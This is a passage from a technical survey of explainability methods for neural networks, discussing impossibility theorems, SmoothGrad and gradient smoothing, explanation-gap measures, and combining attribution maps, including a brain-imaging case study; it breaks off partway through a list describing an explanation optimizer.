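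For real networks, Macdonald and colleagues give each pixel a score between 0 and 1 and minimise the distortion plus a constant $\lambda$ times the sum of the scores. They tested the maps by starting from a random image, restoring the original pixels in order of their scores and recording the distortion. On handwritten digits, the distortion fell faster with their method than with any other they tried, including SHAP, LIME and SmoothGrad. On colour photographs, it fell fastest with their method while few pixels had been restored, but other methods did better at some higher pixel counts. A ranking of methods by faithfulness can therefore depend on how many pixels have been restored when we compare them. Their method also has an advantage in this test, which measures nearly the same thing that the method minimises.

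They also prove that the smallest sufficient set is very hard to find. Unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt, no fast algorithm for networks with $d$ on-off inputs can guarantee a set within a factor of $d^{1-\alpha}$ of the smallest possible size, for any $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. Listing every input already guarantees a factor of $d$, so in the worst case a fast method can't guarantee much better than that. The theorem shows that a short, accurate explanation can exist without our being able to find it, not that such explanations are rare. A long explanation therefore doesn't prove that the network's reasoning is complicated.

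The constant $\lambda$ controls the size of a map only indirectly, so *Interpretable Neural Networks with Frank-Wolfe* (2021) lets the user set a maximum size instead. *A Rate-Distortion Framework for Explaining Black-box Model Decisions* (2021) allows features other than pixels, such as the frequencies in a sound recording. A steady musical note affects every sample in a recording but is only one entry in a list of frequencies. How much accuracy a short explanation loses therefore depends on the features it uses, which is also a reason to explain networks with concepts instead of pixels.

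### How accurate a short list can be

Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026), in *Probabilistic Linear Explanations*, give the example of a classifier that approves a loan application. An explanation that guarantees approval might need six conditions, including the applicant's income, debts, citizenship and years in work. An explanation with only two conditions, a sufficient income and a low ratio of debt to income, might be right for 98% of the applicants who meet them. They call the remaining 2% the relevance error. They argue for short lists of conditions, citing evidence that people can hold about seven items in short-term memory but can usually reason about only four or five interacting ones.

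For numerical predictions, their explanations assign a weight to each of at most $k$ conditions, and the weighted sum must equal the model's output for the input being explained. In one example, a borrower's 8% interest rate is explained by a low debt ratio, which subtracts 3 points, and a short credit history, which adds 11. The relevance error is the average squared difference, suitably scaled, between the output being explained and the model's outputs for other inputs with the same weighted sum.

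They prove that this relevance error is at most $(1 + e^{-\sigma})^k$ times the surrogate's average error over random inputs near $x$. Each condition in those random inputs matches $x$ with probability $1/(1 + e^{-\sigma})$, so the factor is one divided by the chance that all $k$ listed conditions match. With five conditions and completely random inputs ($\sigma = 0$), that chance is 1 in 32. The user cares about those few inputs, and nearly all of the surrogate's error could fall on them, so the relevance error could be up to 32 times the average. If each condition differs from $x$ only 12% of the time ($\sigma = 2$), the factor is about 1.9.

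This theorem limits how bad a short explanation can be, given its average error, and shows why a low average error may not be enough. LIME doesn't require its surrogate to match the model's output at $x$, the input being explained. In tests on classification and regression, Koriche and colleagues found that LIME sometimes had a lower average error than their methods, but it did not reproduce the model's output at $x$, and its relevance error was higher. So even among explanations of the same length, which one is most accurate depends on how we measure accuracy.

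### Explanations that hold only nearby

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, show that eight common methods, including LIME, SHAP, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients, all fit a linear function to the network near the input. The methods differ in which altered inputs they use and how they measure the mismatch between the linear function and the network. The results don't cover Grad-CAM and DeepLIFT, because they don't work this way.

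Their "no free lunch" theorem concerns a network $f$ and a class $G$ of simple functions. Let $d(f, G)$ be the smallest worst-case error over the input space that any function in $G$ can achieve when approximating $f$. However well an explanation from $G$ fits the network in one neighbourhood, its largest error in some other neighbourhood is at least $d(f, G)$.

Take $f(x) = x^2$ for $x$ between 0 and 1, with straight lines as the simple functions. The line that fits best over the whole range is $x - 1/8$. Its largest error is 1/8, and no other line has a smaller one. The tangent at $x = 0.5$, which is $x - 1/4$, is exact at that point but wrong by 1/4 at both ends.

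The theorem proves a conflict between simplicity and accuracy only if "simple" means belonging to $G$ and "accurate" means accurate everywhere. It doesn't show that a map with five features is worse than a map with ten, or that either is wrong near the input it explains. The proof uses a neighbourhood around an input where the explanation fails badly, and people may never use the network on such inputs. If $f$ belongs to $G$, then $d(f, G)$ is zero and there is no conflict.

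### Limits from information theory

Two recent papers measure a function's simplicity by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it. *The Limits of AI Explainability* (Rao, 2025) defines an explanation as a simpler function meant to imitate the model. It proves that any explanation whose Kolmogorov complexity is lower than the model's by more than a fixed constant must differ from the model on at least one input. If the two agreed on every input, the explanation's shorter program would also compute the model, so the model's complexity could not be that much higher.

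The conflict between simplicity and accuracy follows from almost no assumptions, but the theorem guarantees only a single disagreement between the explanation and the model. For example, a model might approve everybody above a certain income except for 100 arbitrary applicants whose names it has stored. The stored names make the model more complex, but the simple income rule is wrong about only those 100 people. Whether such errors matter depends on the inputs the model receives in use. Dasgupta and colleagues point out that an explanation of an animal recogniser could reasonably leave out marsupials in North America but not in Australia.

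Kolmogorov complexity also differs from the size of the network. A network with a million parameters might compute a simple rule, which a short explanation could match perfectly. A short program isn't necessarily easy for a person to follow. The theorem is about imitating the model on *all* inputs, and Rao shows that an explanation for a limited region can be much simpler and still accurate there.

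Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, bring in the difficulty of the task. They prove that four conditions can't all hold at once: the task is complex, the AI performs well, the explanation is short and the explanation is completely faithful. By "completely faithful" they mean that the explanation would let someone calculate the AI's output probabilities for any input as precisely as they liked. Apart from small terms, their inequality is

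$$\mathbb{E}[\log \text{perplexity}] + \text{length of explanation} \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}\big[C(Y \mid X)\big]$$

Perplexity is low when the AI gives a high probability to the correct outputs. $C(Y \mid X)$ is the length of the shortest program that produces the correct output $Y$ from the input $X$.

Data compression gives an intuitive reason for the inequality. If an AI gives high probabilities to the correct outputs, we can use those probabilities to encode each output in a few bits. A completely faithful explanation lets anybody calculate the probabilities, so the explanation and the encoded output are enough to reconstruct the original output. Their combined length therefore can't be much shorter than the shortest program that produces the output.

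The inequality does set simplicity against accuracy, but it barely constrains explanations of classifiers. A label chosen from 1,000 classes takes only about ten bits, so $C(Y \mid X)$ can't be much more than ten, and the inequality doesn't require a long explanation. It matters more for AI systems that generate long texts or images, which are Suzuki and Wang's main concern. Even for these systems, it rules out only *completely* faithful explanations. Suzuki and Wang conclude that researchers should explain the parts of an AI's behaviour that matter for a given use, and that regulators should assume explanations will always be incomplete.

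### Impossibility results about something else

Several other theorems show that explanations can fail for reasons other than being too short. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022), Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues study methods with two properties. First, the scores add up to the difference between the network's output and its output at the baseline (or its average output across baselines, if there are several). Second, if the network is a sum of separate functions of each feature, every feature gets the score it would get from its own function alone. Integrated Gradients and SHAP have both properties.

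An example with one input shows how a single score can lose information. Suppose the baseline is 0 and the actual input is 1. As the input goes from 0 to 1, one network's output rises steadily from 0 to 1. Another network's output rises from 0 to 2 by the halfway point, then falls back to 1. Both outputs increase by 1 overall, so Integrated Gradients gives the input a score of 1 in both cases. But near the actual input, increasing it raises the first network's output and lowers the second's, so a reader can't tell from the score alone which way the output would move.

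Bilodeau and colleagues prove that this can happen for any input and any score if part of the baseline lies outside the region of interest and the possible models include enough piecewise linear functions. Neural networks with ReLU units meet the second condition. Under these assumptions, no way of using the scores to determine whether increasing a feature raises the output, or whether the feature has any effect nearby, is guaranteed to do better than guessing.

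The guarantee has to cover every possible model, including unusual ones, so the researchers also tested the methods on five tabular datasets and three image datasets, with ten networks for each. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed about as well as random guessing in almost all of these tests. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did well on images.

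The one-input example has only one score, so the explanation leaves nothing out. The plain gradient is also a single number, and it correctly shows the effect of a small enough change. But the scores describe the network's behavior over the whole distance from the baseline, while the user wants to know what happens near the input. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding on the exact question and then testing the network directly. In one example, checking whether any of ten pixels in a watermark affects the output takes about 20,000 runs of the network, assuming a limit on how quickly the output can change.

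Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, ask what a user can learn from an explanation of a model for tabular data. The user starts with a set of functions the model might be. After seeing the model's prediction for an input, the user can rule out every function that would have given a different prediction. The explanation is informative if it lets the user rule out further possibilities for how the model treats other inputs.

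If the user knows that the model is linear, the prediction and gradient at one point determine the whole function. But if the model may also have wiggles too small to noticeably affect its predictions, the gradient could come from a wiggle, so the user can't infer predictions elsewhere from it. Günther and colleagues prove similar results for other methods. SHAP is uninformative if the model could be a decision tree of any depth, but informative if the depth has a known limit. For trees of any depth, a rule is informative if it holds for all the inputs it covers, but not if it holds for only 99% of them.

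In these results, an explanation is useful only if the *model* is simple. A longer explanation doesn't necessarily help, because SHAP already scores every feature. Adding a different kind of information can help, such as a guarantee that the gradient changes slowly near the input.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when features are collinear, meaning that they carry overlapping information, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete all at once. Equally good models may rely on different features from an overlapping pair, and a ranking that is faithful to each model must then change from one model to the next, even if every ranking is equally simple.

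### A curve to choose from, or a fault in the measures

Some researchers treat the conflict between simplicity and accuracy as a choice rather than an obstacle. Weld and Bansal propose interactive systems in which users start with a short explanation and ask for more detail until they are satisfied, so no single length has to suit everybody. But this relies on users knowing when to ask, and a plausible explanation gives them little reason to. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest showing users an estimate of the surrogate's accuracy along with the explanation, which would at least warn them when a short explanation fits the network badly.

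Another objection is that some of the apparent conflict comes from the measures. As Subhash and colleagues found, researchers use the same word for different formulas, so two papers can report different trade-offs without disagreeing about any explanation. Faithfulness correlation can even give the wrong answer about whether simplifying a map made it worse. Take a network that uses its inputs almost equally, $f = 2.6a + 2.5b + 2.5c + 2.4d$, and again keep only the largest scores:

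| Map | Faithfulness correlation | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 2.6, 2.5, 2.5, 2.4 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 2.6, 2.5, 2.5, 0 | 0.84 | 1.44 |
| 2.6, 2.5, 0, 0 | 0.72 | 3.00 |
| 2.6, 0, 0, 0 | 0.82 | 4.57 |
| 1, 0, 0, −1 | 1.00 | 6.66 |

Going from two scores to one raises the correlation but also increases the squared error. The last map, which is even worse, leaves out $b$ and $c$ and marks $d$ as evidence against the output, yet its correlation is perfect. This is because adding a constant to all the scores doesn't change the correlation, and the four weights are nearly equal. A researcher who used only correlation would conclude that simplifying loses no accuracy here, but this network is the hardest of the three linear examples to explain briefly.

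The measures can also make a trade-off look unavoidable when both qualities could improve. Suppose a method estimates the map for $9a + b$ from a small random sample and gets 9, 1, 2, −1 instead of 9, 1, 0, 0. Its correlation is 0.96 and its entropy is 0.94. Keeping only the largest score raises the correlation to 0.99 and lowers the entropy to zero, because most of what we removed was error. A map has to lose accuracy to become shorter only if it is already as accurate as possible for its length.

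Changing the network can also change the trade-off. *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* (2025) describes how methods such as SmoothGrad produce simpler maps by explaining a smoother surrogate, which makes the maps somewhat less faithful to the original network. When the researchers instead made networks depend less on fine detail, the plain gradient maps became simpler without a surrogate. This is like replacing $4a + 3b + 2c + d$ with $9a + b$. A short explanation of the new function is more accurate, but it doesn't help anyone who needs to explain the original network.

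## Smoothing a gradient map and what it removes

SmoothGrad's noise level controls how much it simplifies a gradient map. With no added noise, it gives the plain gradient map, which usually looks grainy, and the grain fades as the noise increases. Smoothing makes the map less faithful if the grain shows how the network uses individual pixels, because it removes part of the explanation. But if the grain is an accident of the exact point where the gradient was measured, smoothing may make the map more accurate.

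### Where the grain comes from

A ReLU unit has a slope of 1 when its input is positive and 0 when its input is negative. A network of such units therefore behaves like a surface of flat pieces joined at edges, and its gradient jumps at every edge. Smilkov and colleagues moved in a straight line from a photograph to a slightly altered copy that a person could not distinguish from it, and recorded one pixel's gradient along the way. The network classified every picture on the line correctly, but the gradient fluctuated sharply. A plain gradient map of the photograph shows only the values at the start of that line.

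Yeh and colleagues give a function of two inputs with the same problem. In compact form it is

$$f(a,b) = \frac{a+b}{2} + \frac{r}{2}$$

where $r$ is the distance from $|a-b|$ to the nearest even whole number. Since $r$ is never more than 1, the output is always within 0.5 of the average of the two inputs. But this small ripple makes the gradient switch between (1, 0) and (0, 1). At the point (20, 11.9) all the credit goes to $a$, and at (20, 12.1) it all goes to $b$.

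ReLU units cause some of the grain, but Muzellec, Fel and colleagues (2023), in *Saliency Strikes Back*, traced much of it to max-pooling, a step that shrinks a grid by keeping only the largest value in each small block. On the backward pass, the gradient goes only to the unit that had the largest value, which leaves a checkerboard pattern. Fine detail increased at each max-pooling step even in an untrained network, so some of the grain comes from the network's design rather than its training. The checkerboard still shows the derivatives correctly, because a tiny change to a discarded value has no effect on the output.

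### Averaging as a filter

Averaging the gradients of many noisy copies gives the same result as averaging the network's outputs first and then taking the gradient:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\varepsilon}\big[\nabla f(x+\varepsilon)\big] = \nabla\, \mathbb{E}_{\varepsilon}\big[f(x+\varepsilon)\big]$$

With enough noisy copies of the input, SmoothGrad gives the plain gradient map of a different function, a blurred version of the network. *Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution* (2020) states this equivalence for networks in general.

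The network's output can be treated as a sum of waves, some of which rise and fall slowly as the pixel values change and others quickly. Blurring with Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ multiplies the height of a wave that repeats every $T$ units by $\exp(-2\pi^2\sigma^2/T^2)$. If $\sigma$ is 1, a wave that repeats every 20 units keeps 95% of its height, and one that repeats every 2 units keeps 0.7%. Taking a gradient amplifies quick waves relative to slow ones, because a quick wave is steep even when it is small. In the two-input function, noise with $\sigma = 1$ removes nearly all of the ripple and leaves a gradient of (0.5, 0.5).

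The user has to choose the noise level. Smilkov and colleagues judged by eye that noise of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values worked well, though the best level varied from image to image. Using more than 50 noisy copies of the image made little visible difference.

Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, found a quicker way to get a similar result. They replaced ReLU with the softplus function, which rounds off its corner:

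$$\mathrm{softplus}_\beta(z) = \frac{1}{\beta}\ln\big(1 + e^{\beta z}\big)$$

Dombrowski and colleagues replaced ReLU with softplus, which rounds off ReLU's corner, and a smaller $\beta$ makes it rounder. They proved that, for a one-layer network, this replacement gives the same map as averaging the gradient over very nearly Gaussian noise. In deeper networks, the two methods' maps only looked similar. The replacement takes one backward pass, while SmoothGrad typically takes 10 to 50. Dombrowski and colleagues left the trained weights alone and used softplus only while computing the map, so their method also explains a surrogate rather than the original network.

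### Expected frequency and the explanation gap

*On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, by Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues, tries to measure what smoothing gains and what it loses on a single scale. Its measure of complexity treats the map itself as a sum of waves across the image. Broad blobs have low spatial frequencies and isolated specks have high ones. The power spectrum $S(\omega)$ gives the share of the map's variation at each frequency $\omega$, and the *expected frequency* is the average:

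$$\mathrm{EF} = \int \omega\, S(\omega)\, d\omega$$

A map with 80% of its power at frequency 5 and 20% at frequency 50 has an expected frequency of 14. If the power were split equally, it would be 27.5. Unlike the entropy of the scores, this measure depends on where the scores are in the image. Mehrpanah and colleagues first convert the scores to ranks so that their size doesn't affect the result.

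For faithfulness, they define the *explanation gap* between a network $f$ and the surrogate $\tilde f$ that a method really explains:

$$\mathcal{G}(f,\tilde f) = \int_{x \in \mathcal{X}} \big\|\nabla f(x) - \nabla \tilde f(x)\big\|^2\, dx$$

Here $\mathcal{X}$ is the training data. The plain gradient uses no surrogate, so its gap is zero. Most other methods never write their surrogate down, which makes the gap hard to compute. Mehrpanah and colleagues argue that surrogates differ from the network mainly in having less high-frequency content, and they use the change in expected frequency as a proxy:

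$$\Delta\mathrm{EF} = \big|\mathrm{EF}(\text{plain gradient map}) - \mathrm{EF}(\text{the method's map})\big|$$

This argument involves two kinds of frequency. One describes how the network's output changes as pixel values change, and the other describes how the map changes from one pixel to the next. SmoothGrad acts directly only on the first, because it never averages neighbouring pixels. Mehrpanah and colleagues' main theorem connects the two for data such as photographs, in which neighbouring pixels tend to be similar. It shows that the more abruptly a network's output changes, the more fine detail its gradient maps contain. For example, if a row of pixels gets gradually brighter and the network's response changes sharply at a certain brightness, the gradient jumps between neighbouring pixels where the row reaches that brightness, which adds fine detail to the map.

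The proof replaces the network with a kernel method, which compares each input with stored training examples and approximates a very wide network. It also assumes that brightness changes continuously across the image, which rules out sharp edges, as Mehrpanah and colleagues acknowledge. The theorem therefore needs experimental support. The researchers trained networks with softplus units on several image collections, using ten random starting points for each. On average, the expected frequency of the plain gradient maps rose with $\beta$, as the theory predicts.

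### What the measurements show

They then compared explanation methods on four networks. Two were small networks trained on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, one with ReLU units and one with softplus units ($\beta = 0.9$). The other two, ResNet-50 and ViT-B16, were already trained on ImageNet. ResNet-50 uses ReLU, and ViT-B16 is a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches. Each cell gives the expected frequency, with the proxy for the gap in brackets. The values are averages over 1,000 images, scaled by 10⁴.

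| Method | Imagenette, ReLU | Imagenette, softplus | ImageNet, ResNet-50 | ImageNet, ViT-B16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.390 (0) | 0.202 (0) | 0.263 (0) | 0.222 (0) |
| SmoothGrad | 0.286 (0.104) | 0.196 (0.005) | 0.247 (0.017) | 0.221 (0.001) |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.396 (0.007) | 0.205 (0.003) | 0.253 (0.010) | 0.221 (0.001) |
| DeepLIFT | 0.394 (0.005) | 0.204 (0.002) | 0.254 (0.009) | 0.224 (0.003) |
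| Guided Backpropagation | 0.300 (0.090) | 0.202 (0) | 0.294 (0.031) | 0.222 (0) |
| Grad-CAM | 0.293 (0.097) | 0.177 (0.025) | 0.133 (0.130) | 0.181 (0.041) |

One online copy of the paper lists 1.133 for Grad-CAM on ResNet-50. That must be an error, because the gap would then be 0.870 instead of 0.130. The published conference version has 0.133, which gives the 0.130 gap.

SmoothGrad lowered the expected frequency by 27% on the Imagenette network with ReLU units but by only 6% on ResNet-50, where Grad-CAM halved it. Guided Backpropagation changed nothing on the two networks without ReLU units, probably because it works by altering how the gradient passes back through those units.

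The apparent strict trade-off in the table follows from the definition of the proxy. The proxy is the distance from the plain gradient's expected frequency, so any method that lowers the expected frequency must increase the proxy by the same amount. This is why the two numbers add up to 0.390 on the first network for SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM and Guided Backpropagation. The figures show how strongly each method smooths a given network's maps, but they cannot show whether smoothing makes a map less faithful.

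The proxy also doesn't depend on where the highlighted areas are. Moving a whole map sideways leaves its power spectrum unchanged, which Mehrpanah and colleagues count as an advantage. But if a map highlighted the sofa next to the cat instead of the cat, with the same pattern of scores, its measured gap would be zero. SmoothGrad doesn't need a proxy, because its map already estimates the surrogate's gradient. The squared difference between that map and the plain gradient map, averaged over images, would estimate the gap directly.

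### Is the plain gradient the right standard?

Even if the explanation gap were measured perfectly, the plain gradient would count as completely faithful. The plain gradient is exactly right about infinitely small changes to the input, but people usually want to know about larger ones. In the earlier example of a network with one input and one ReLU, the plain gradient at $x = 2$ assigned no importance to the only input, yet its explanation gap would be zero. In the experiments that removed pixels and retrained the network, the plain gradient was no better than random choice at identifying informative pixels.

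At (20, 11.9), the two-input function outputs 16, and raising $b$ by 4 raises the output to 18. The plain gradient, (1, 0), predicts no change, while the smoothed gradient, (0.5, 0.5), correctly predicts a rise of 2. If $b$ rises by only 0.05, the output stays the same, so the plain gradient is right and the smoothed one is wrong. The gap shows that the two gradients differ, but which one is more faithful depends on the size of the change.

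Yeh and colleagues tested this on real networks using infidelity, the squared error in predicting how the output changes. Smoothing cut the infidelity of the plain gradient by more than half on handwritten digits, from 4.12 to 1.84. For the gradient multiplied by the input, infidelity fell from 15.99 to 13.94 on CIFAR-10 and only from 0.25 to 0.24 on ImageNet. Each result is an average over 50 images.

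They also prove that smoothing must help under a certain condition. Roughly, the network's output has to change in similar ways at neighbouring inputs while the maps vary a lot, and the maps' errors have to point in different directions so that they cancel in the average. A particular network may not meet this condition. When Yeh and colleagues increased the amount of smoothing on digits, infidelity first fell and then gradually rose. The maps became more stable throughout, so stability alone is a poor guide to how much smoothing to use.

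Lower infidelity did not necessarily help people either. Yeh and colleagues put a picture of a bird or frog beside a caption and trained one network to rely on the picture and another to rely on the caption. They then asked 16 people to tell from a map which half a network was using. Smoothing lowered the infidelity of the plain gradient from 0.55 to 0.38, but people's accuracy rose only from 47% to 50%, the rate expected from guessing. A map designed to minimise infidelity for this task raised accuracy to 88%. Each kind of map received only 32 answers, enough to distinguish 88% from guessing but not to detect a small benefit from smoothing.

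Muzellec and colleagues smoothed the map itself by removing spatial frequencies above a cut-off. This raised the score for insertion minus deletion for all the gradient methods they tested. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because they chose each cut-off to maximise that same score on training images, and insertion tends to favour broader maps. In another test, which doesn't have this problem, they altered the input and used the gradient to predict the new output, before and after filtering. The filtered gradient's error was close to the original's and lower than the error with a shuffled gradient or no gradient. For those changes, removing the fine detail did little harm to the prediction but did not improve it.

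Another reason not to rely on one raw gradient is that an attacker can manipulate the map. Dombrowski and colleagues made barely visible changes to photographs that kept the network's output almost the same but could make the map look like almost anything. They gave a picture of a dog the map of a cat, and gave another picture a map that spelled out that it was manipulated. The attack worked on all six explanation methods they tried, including Integrated Gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation.

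The plain gradient can be manipulated because the network's sharp curvature allows the gradient to change greatly over a tiny distance. The manipulated map is still the correct gradient of the altered image, so its explanation gap is zero. But a doctor would reasonably expect two scans that look the same and get the same answer to have similar explanations. Computing the map with softplus largely restored the original explanation. An attacker who knows about the smoothing can target the smoothed map too, but both softplus and SmoothGrad made such attacks much less effective.

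### Training a smoother network

The table shows one large reduction in expected frequency without a surrogate. Training the Imagenette network with softplus instead of ReLU lowered the plain gradient's expected frequency from 0.390 to 0.202 and left the gap at zero. Unlike in Dombrowski and colleagues' work, the softplus network here also makes the predictions. Adding SmoothGrad lowered the expected frequency only slightly further, to 0.196.

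Mehrpanah and colleagues note on their conference poster that the smoother maps come with a "corresponding accuracy drop". To compare networks of similar quality, they stopped training on Imagenette once accuracy on held-out images reached 60%, which is low for a task with ten classes, so their main comparison is between two weak networks. When they removed this limit and trained for about 200 epochs (passes through the data), the smoother networks were less accurate than the ReLU network. The link between $\beta$ and fine detail in the maps was also less clear in these longer runs. The experiments leave open how much accuracy a strong network would lose for maps this smooth.

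A smooth activation function does not always produce simpler maps. When the researchers trained vision transformers on Imagenette, the version with ReLU had an expected frequency of 0.239 and the version with GELU, a smooth alternative, had 0.248, the reverse of the order the theory predicts. The researchers suggest that the kernel approximation behind the theorem may not suit transformers. Batch normalisation, which rescales the values inside a network during training, also affected the maps, making them considerably grainier.

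Adding random noise to the training images takes less computation, but the evidence for it is mixed. Smilkov and colleagues found that it made gradient maps visibly cleaner, and that combining it with SmoothGrad gave the most coherent maps. Mehrpanah and colleagues found that it had almost no effect on the fine detail in the power spectrum.

Adversarial training is a more demanding approach that trains the network on images altered to fool it. This tends to reduce the network's curvature, so the gradient stays accurate over a larger distance. On images of digits, Yeh and colleagues measured an infidelity of 2.42 for the gradient multiplied by the input on an ordinary network and 0.36 on an adversarially trained one. Smoothing the map from the adversarially trained network reduced its infidelity only to 0.35.

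But infidelity depends on the scale of the network's outputs, so comparing it across networks is risky. Yeh and colleagues also computed an explanation to minimise infidelity, the best in the experiment, and its infidelity fell by a similar proportion, from 0.46 to 0.06. Part of the improvement may simply be due to the second network's output changing less when parts of the image were removed. Adversarial training can also reduce accuracy on ordinary images, as it did in the earlier study with graduate students.

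None of these training methods explains a network that is already in use. Suppose a hospital wants to know why its current network missed a tumour. It could train a smoother network on the same scans, if it still had them, but the new network might find the tumour, or miss it for a different reason. The new network's gradient map would have an explanation gap of zero only for the new network. For the original network, the hospital can still use SmoothGrad or replace ReLU with softplus while computing the map. It should then test whether the smoothed map is better than the raw map at predicting the effect of changes as large as the ones it cares about, such as removing a suspicious region.

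## Combining several explanations to improve both scores

Explanation methods often disagree about the same prediction. In *Solving the enigma*, Mamalakis, Mamalakis and colleagues (2025) applied several methods to a network that classifies small photographs. For one picture of an aeroplane, the plain gradient and DeepLIFT marked mainly the nose, one version of SHAP marked the tail, and another marked the nose and body. Anyone who wants to know what the network used has to choose one of these maps or combine them. SmoothGrad combines maps from a single method, but several research groups have tried to merge maps from different methods into one that is more faithful and simpler than any of them.

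Two methods can disagree and both be correct. In the earlier example of a function that returns the smaller of two inputs, Integrated Gradients gave scores of 1 and 0, while Shapley values gave 0.5 and 0.5. The methods define importance differently, and each pair of scores is correct under its own definition, but their average, 0.75 and 0.25, is correct under neither. Averaging makes more sense when several methods estimate the same quantity with different errors, because the errors partly cancel.

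### What averaging can improve

Bhatt and colleagues gave a practical reason for combining methods: no single method was always the most faithful. For a network that predicts sepsis from hospital records, DeepLIFT had a faithfulness correlation of 0.84 in one setting, compared with 0.31 for SHAP. When the test removed larger subsets of features, DeepLIFT fell to 0.43 and Integrated Gradients came first with 0.68.

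They also proved that the distance between the average map and the ideal explanation is never more than the average distance of the individual maps. This doesn't establish their conclusion that combining methods does better than using one alone. If one map is at a distance of 1 from the ideal and another is at a distance of 9 in the same direction, their average is at a distance of 5. On average, picking one of the two at random does equally well, and using the better one does much better. The proof also assumes that there is a single ideal explanation.

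Averaging can increase complexity. Bhatt and colleagues give the example of two maps with two features each, $(-1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$. Each has an entropy of 0, but their average, $(-0.5, 0.5)$, has an entropy of $\ln 2$, the maximum for two features.

This is the usual result, because entropy is a concave function. If $p$ and $q$ are the shares of weight in two maps without negative scores, and $w$ is between 0 and 1, then

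$$H\big(wp + (1-w)q\big) \;\ge\; w\,H(p) + (1-w)\,H(q)$$

The average of such maps can therefore never be simpler than the simplest of them. An average can be simpler than every map in it only if the maps give some feature opposite signs. For example, $(0.8, 0.2)$ and $(0.8, -0.2)$ each have an entropy of 0.50, but their average, $(0.8, 0)$, has an entropy of 0.

### Two ways to keep the combined map simple

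Bhatt and colleagues designed two procedures that never return a map with higher entropy than the simplest original. The first, which works like gradient descent, starts from each original map and moves one feature's score at a time towards the average, keeping a step only if it lowers the entropy. It also does the same from the average towards each original, then returns the simplest map it found.

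The second procedure finds the simplest map on the straight line between each pair of maps. The resulting maps become the new set, and the procedure repeats for a fixed number of rounds.

Given $(-1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, both procedures avoid the problem by returning one of the two original maps instead of combining them, since any mixture has a higher entropy. If the network uses both features equally, the complicated average was correct, and the single map leaves out half of the explanation.

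These procedures produced the drop in entropy described earlier for a handwritten digit, where DeepLIFT's map was the simplest original:

| Map | Entropy | Effective pixels |
|---|---|---|
| DeepLIFT | 3.688 | 40 |
| Weighted average | 3.685 | 40 |
| First procedure | 3.575 | 36 |
| Second procedure | 3.208 | 25 |

The weighted average gained almost nothing, as we would expect from the inequality. The second procedure made the map much simpler, but Bhatt and colleagues give no faithfulness scores for the combined maps, so we don't know how the simplification affected faithfulness. They optimised one quality at a time and left optimising several together to future work.

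Another of their methods combines explanations of different *inputs*. To explain the prediction for one patient, it averages the Shapley values of the most similar patients in the training data, giving closer patients more weight. On the hospital records, this made explanations more stable, reducing the average change between explanations of nearby inputs from 0.47 to 0.31, but entropy rose from 2.33 to 2.61. On two other datasets, stability improved and entropy fell slightly. The method uses the patient's own record only to choose and weight the neighbours, so the explanation could miss whatever is unusual about that patient.

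### Detecting a variable fold in the brain

The most ambitious attempt to improve both scores comes from brain imaging research on the paracingulate sulcus, a fold on the inner surface of the frontal lobe that only some people have. It forms before birth and runs parallel to a larger fold, the cingulate sulcus. Researchers study it because its shape is associated with hallucinations in schizophrenia. It varies so much that experts can disagree about how to label it.

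Mamalakis, Al-Manea and colleagues (2023), in *An explainable three dimensional framework to uncover learning patterns*, trained networks to detect this fold in MRI scans of 596 people in Oslo. Of these, 183 had a diagnosis on the schizophrenia spectrum, 151 had one on the bipolar spectrum, and 262 were healthy controls. Two experts labelled the scans. The better network correctly classified about 73% of test scans of the left hemisphere but only about 58% of those of the right. Guessing between two equally common classes would give 50%.

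The researchers wanted a single *global* explanation of what the network had learned from the whole collection. They computed three-dimensional Grad-CAM and SHAP maps and summarised each kind in one average using principal component analysis, which finds the main patterns of variation in a set of images. They summarised the brain images themselves in the same way and called the result Shape. The final explanation was a weighted average of the three summaries, with a weight of 0.85 for Shape and weights of 0.5 and 0.1 for the other two.

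Shape therefore supplied 59% of the total weight, although it describes how people's brains vary and contains no information about the network. The combined explanation still had higher faithfulness correlations (0.19 to 0.27) than Grad-CAM and SHAP (0.04 to 0.20).

The test used by Mamalakis and colleagues probably favoured maps that resemble the input, because it replaced voxels in the network's input, the Shape image, with zeros. Replacing a voxel that is already close to zero changes the output very little, whatever the network has learned, while replacing a bright voxel may change it a lot. If a network just added up all the voxels, a copy of the input would correlate perfectly with the changes in output.

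Their comparison of weights fits this interpretation. When they reduced Shape's weight to 0.1, the correlations fell to between 0.05 and 0.17. They attribute Shape's benefit to the importance of the input's features, but scoring Shape alone would show how much of it depends on the network.

The scores are also imprecise, because each correlation used only 70 random alterations. The standard error is about 0.12, as large as many of the differences between methods. The combined explanation did better in all eight comparisons, which is probably not due to chance alone. But the researchers had chosen its weights to get high faithfulness scores, and the results table uses whichever set of weights scored better for each kind of brain image.

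The combined explanation was no simpler than the others. Its entropy was between 14.56 and 14.59, and Grad-CAM's was lower for the left hemisphere. The combined explanation also did not focus specifically on the region where the paracingulate sulcus lies when present. The researchers suggest that the network may have relied on other folds that tend to develop along with this sulcus, but the explanation may instead have missed what the network used. Most of the explanation did not come from the network, so it cannot show which possibility is correct.

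### The explanation optimizer

In *Solving the enigma*, some of the same researchers trained a network to do the combining. They used the same 596 people and a classifier with about 75% accuracy on validation scans, which are scans set aside for tuning. They also tested the idea on CIFAR-10, with a classifier that was right slightly more than 80% of the time. For each input, the optimizer works as follows:

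1. Eight methods each produce a map. They are the plain gradient, DeepLIFT, Integrated Gradients, three versions of SHAP, Guided Backpropagation, and Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a Grad-CAM map by a Guided Backpropagation map.
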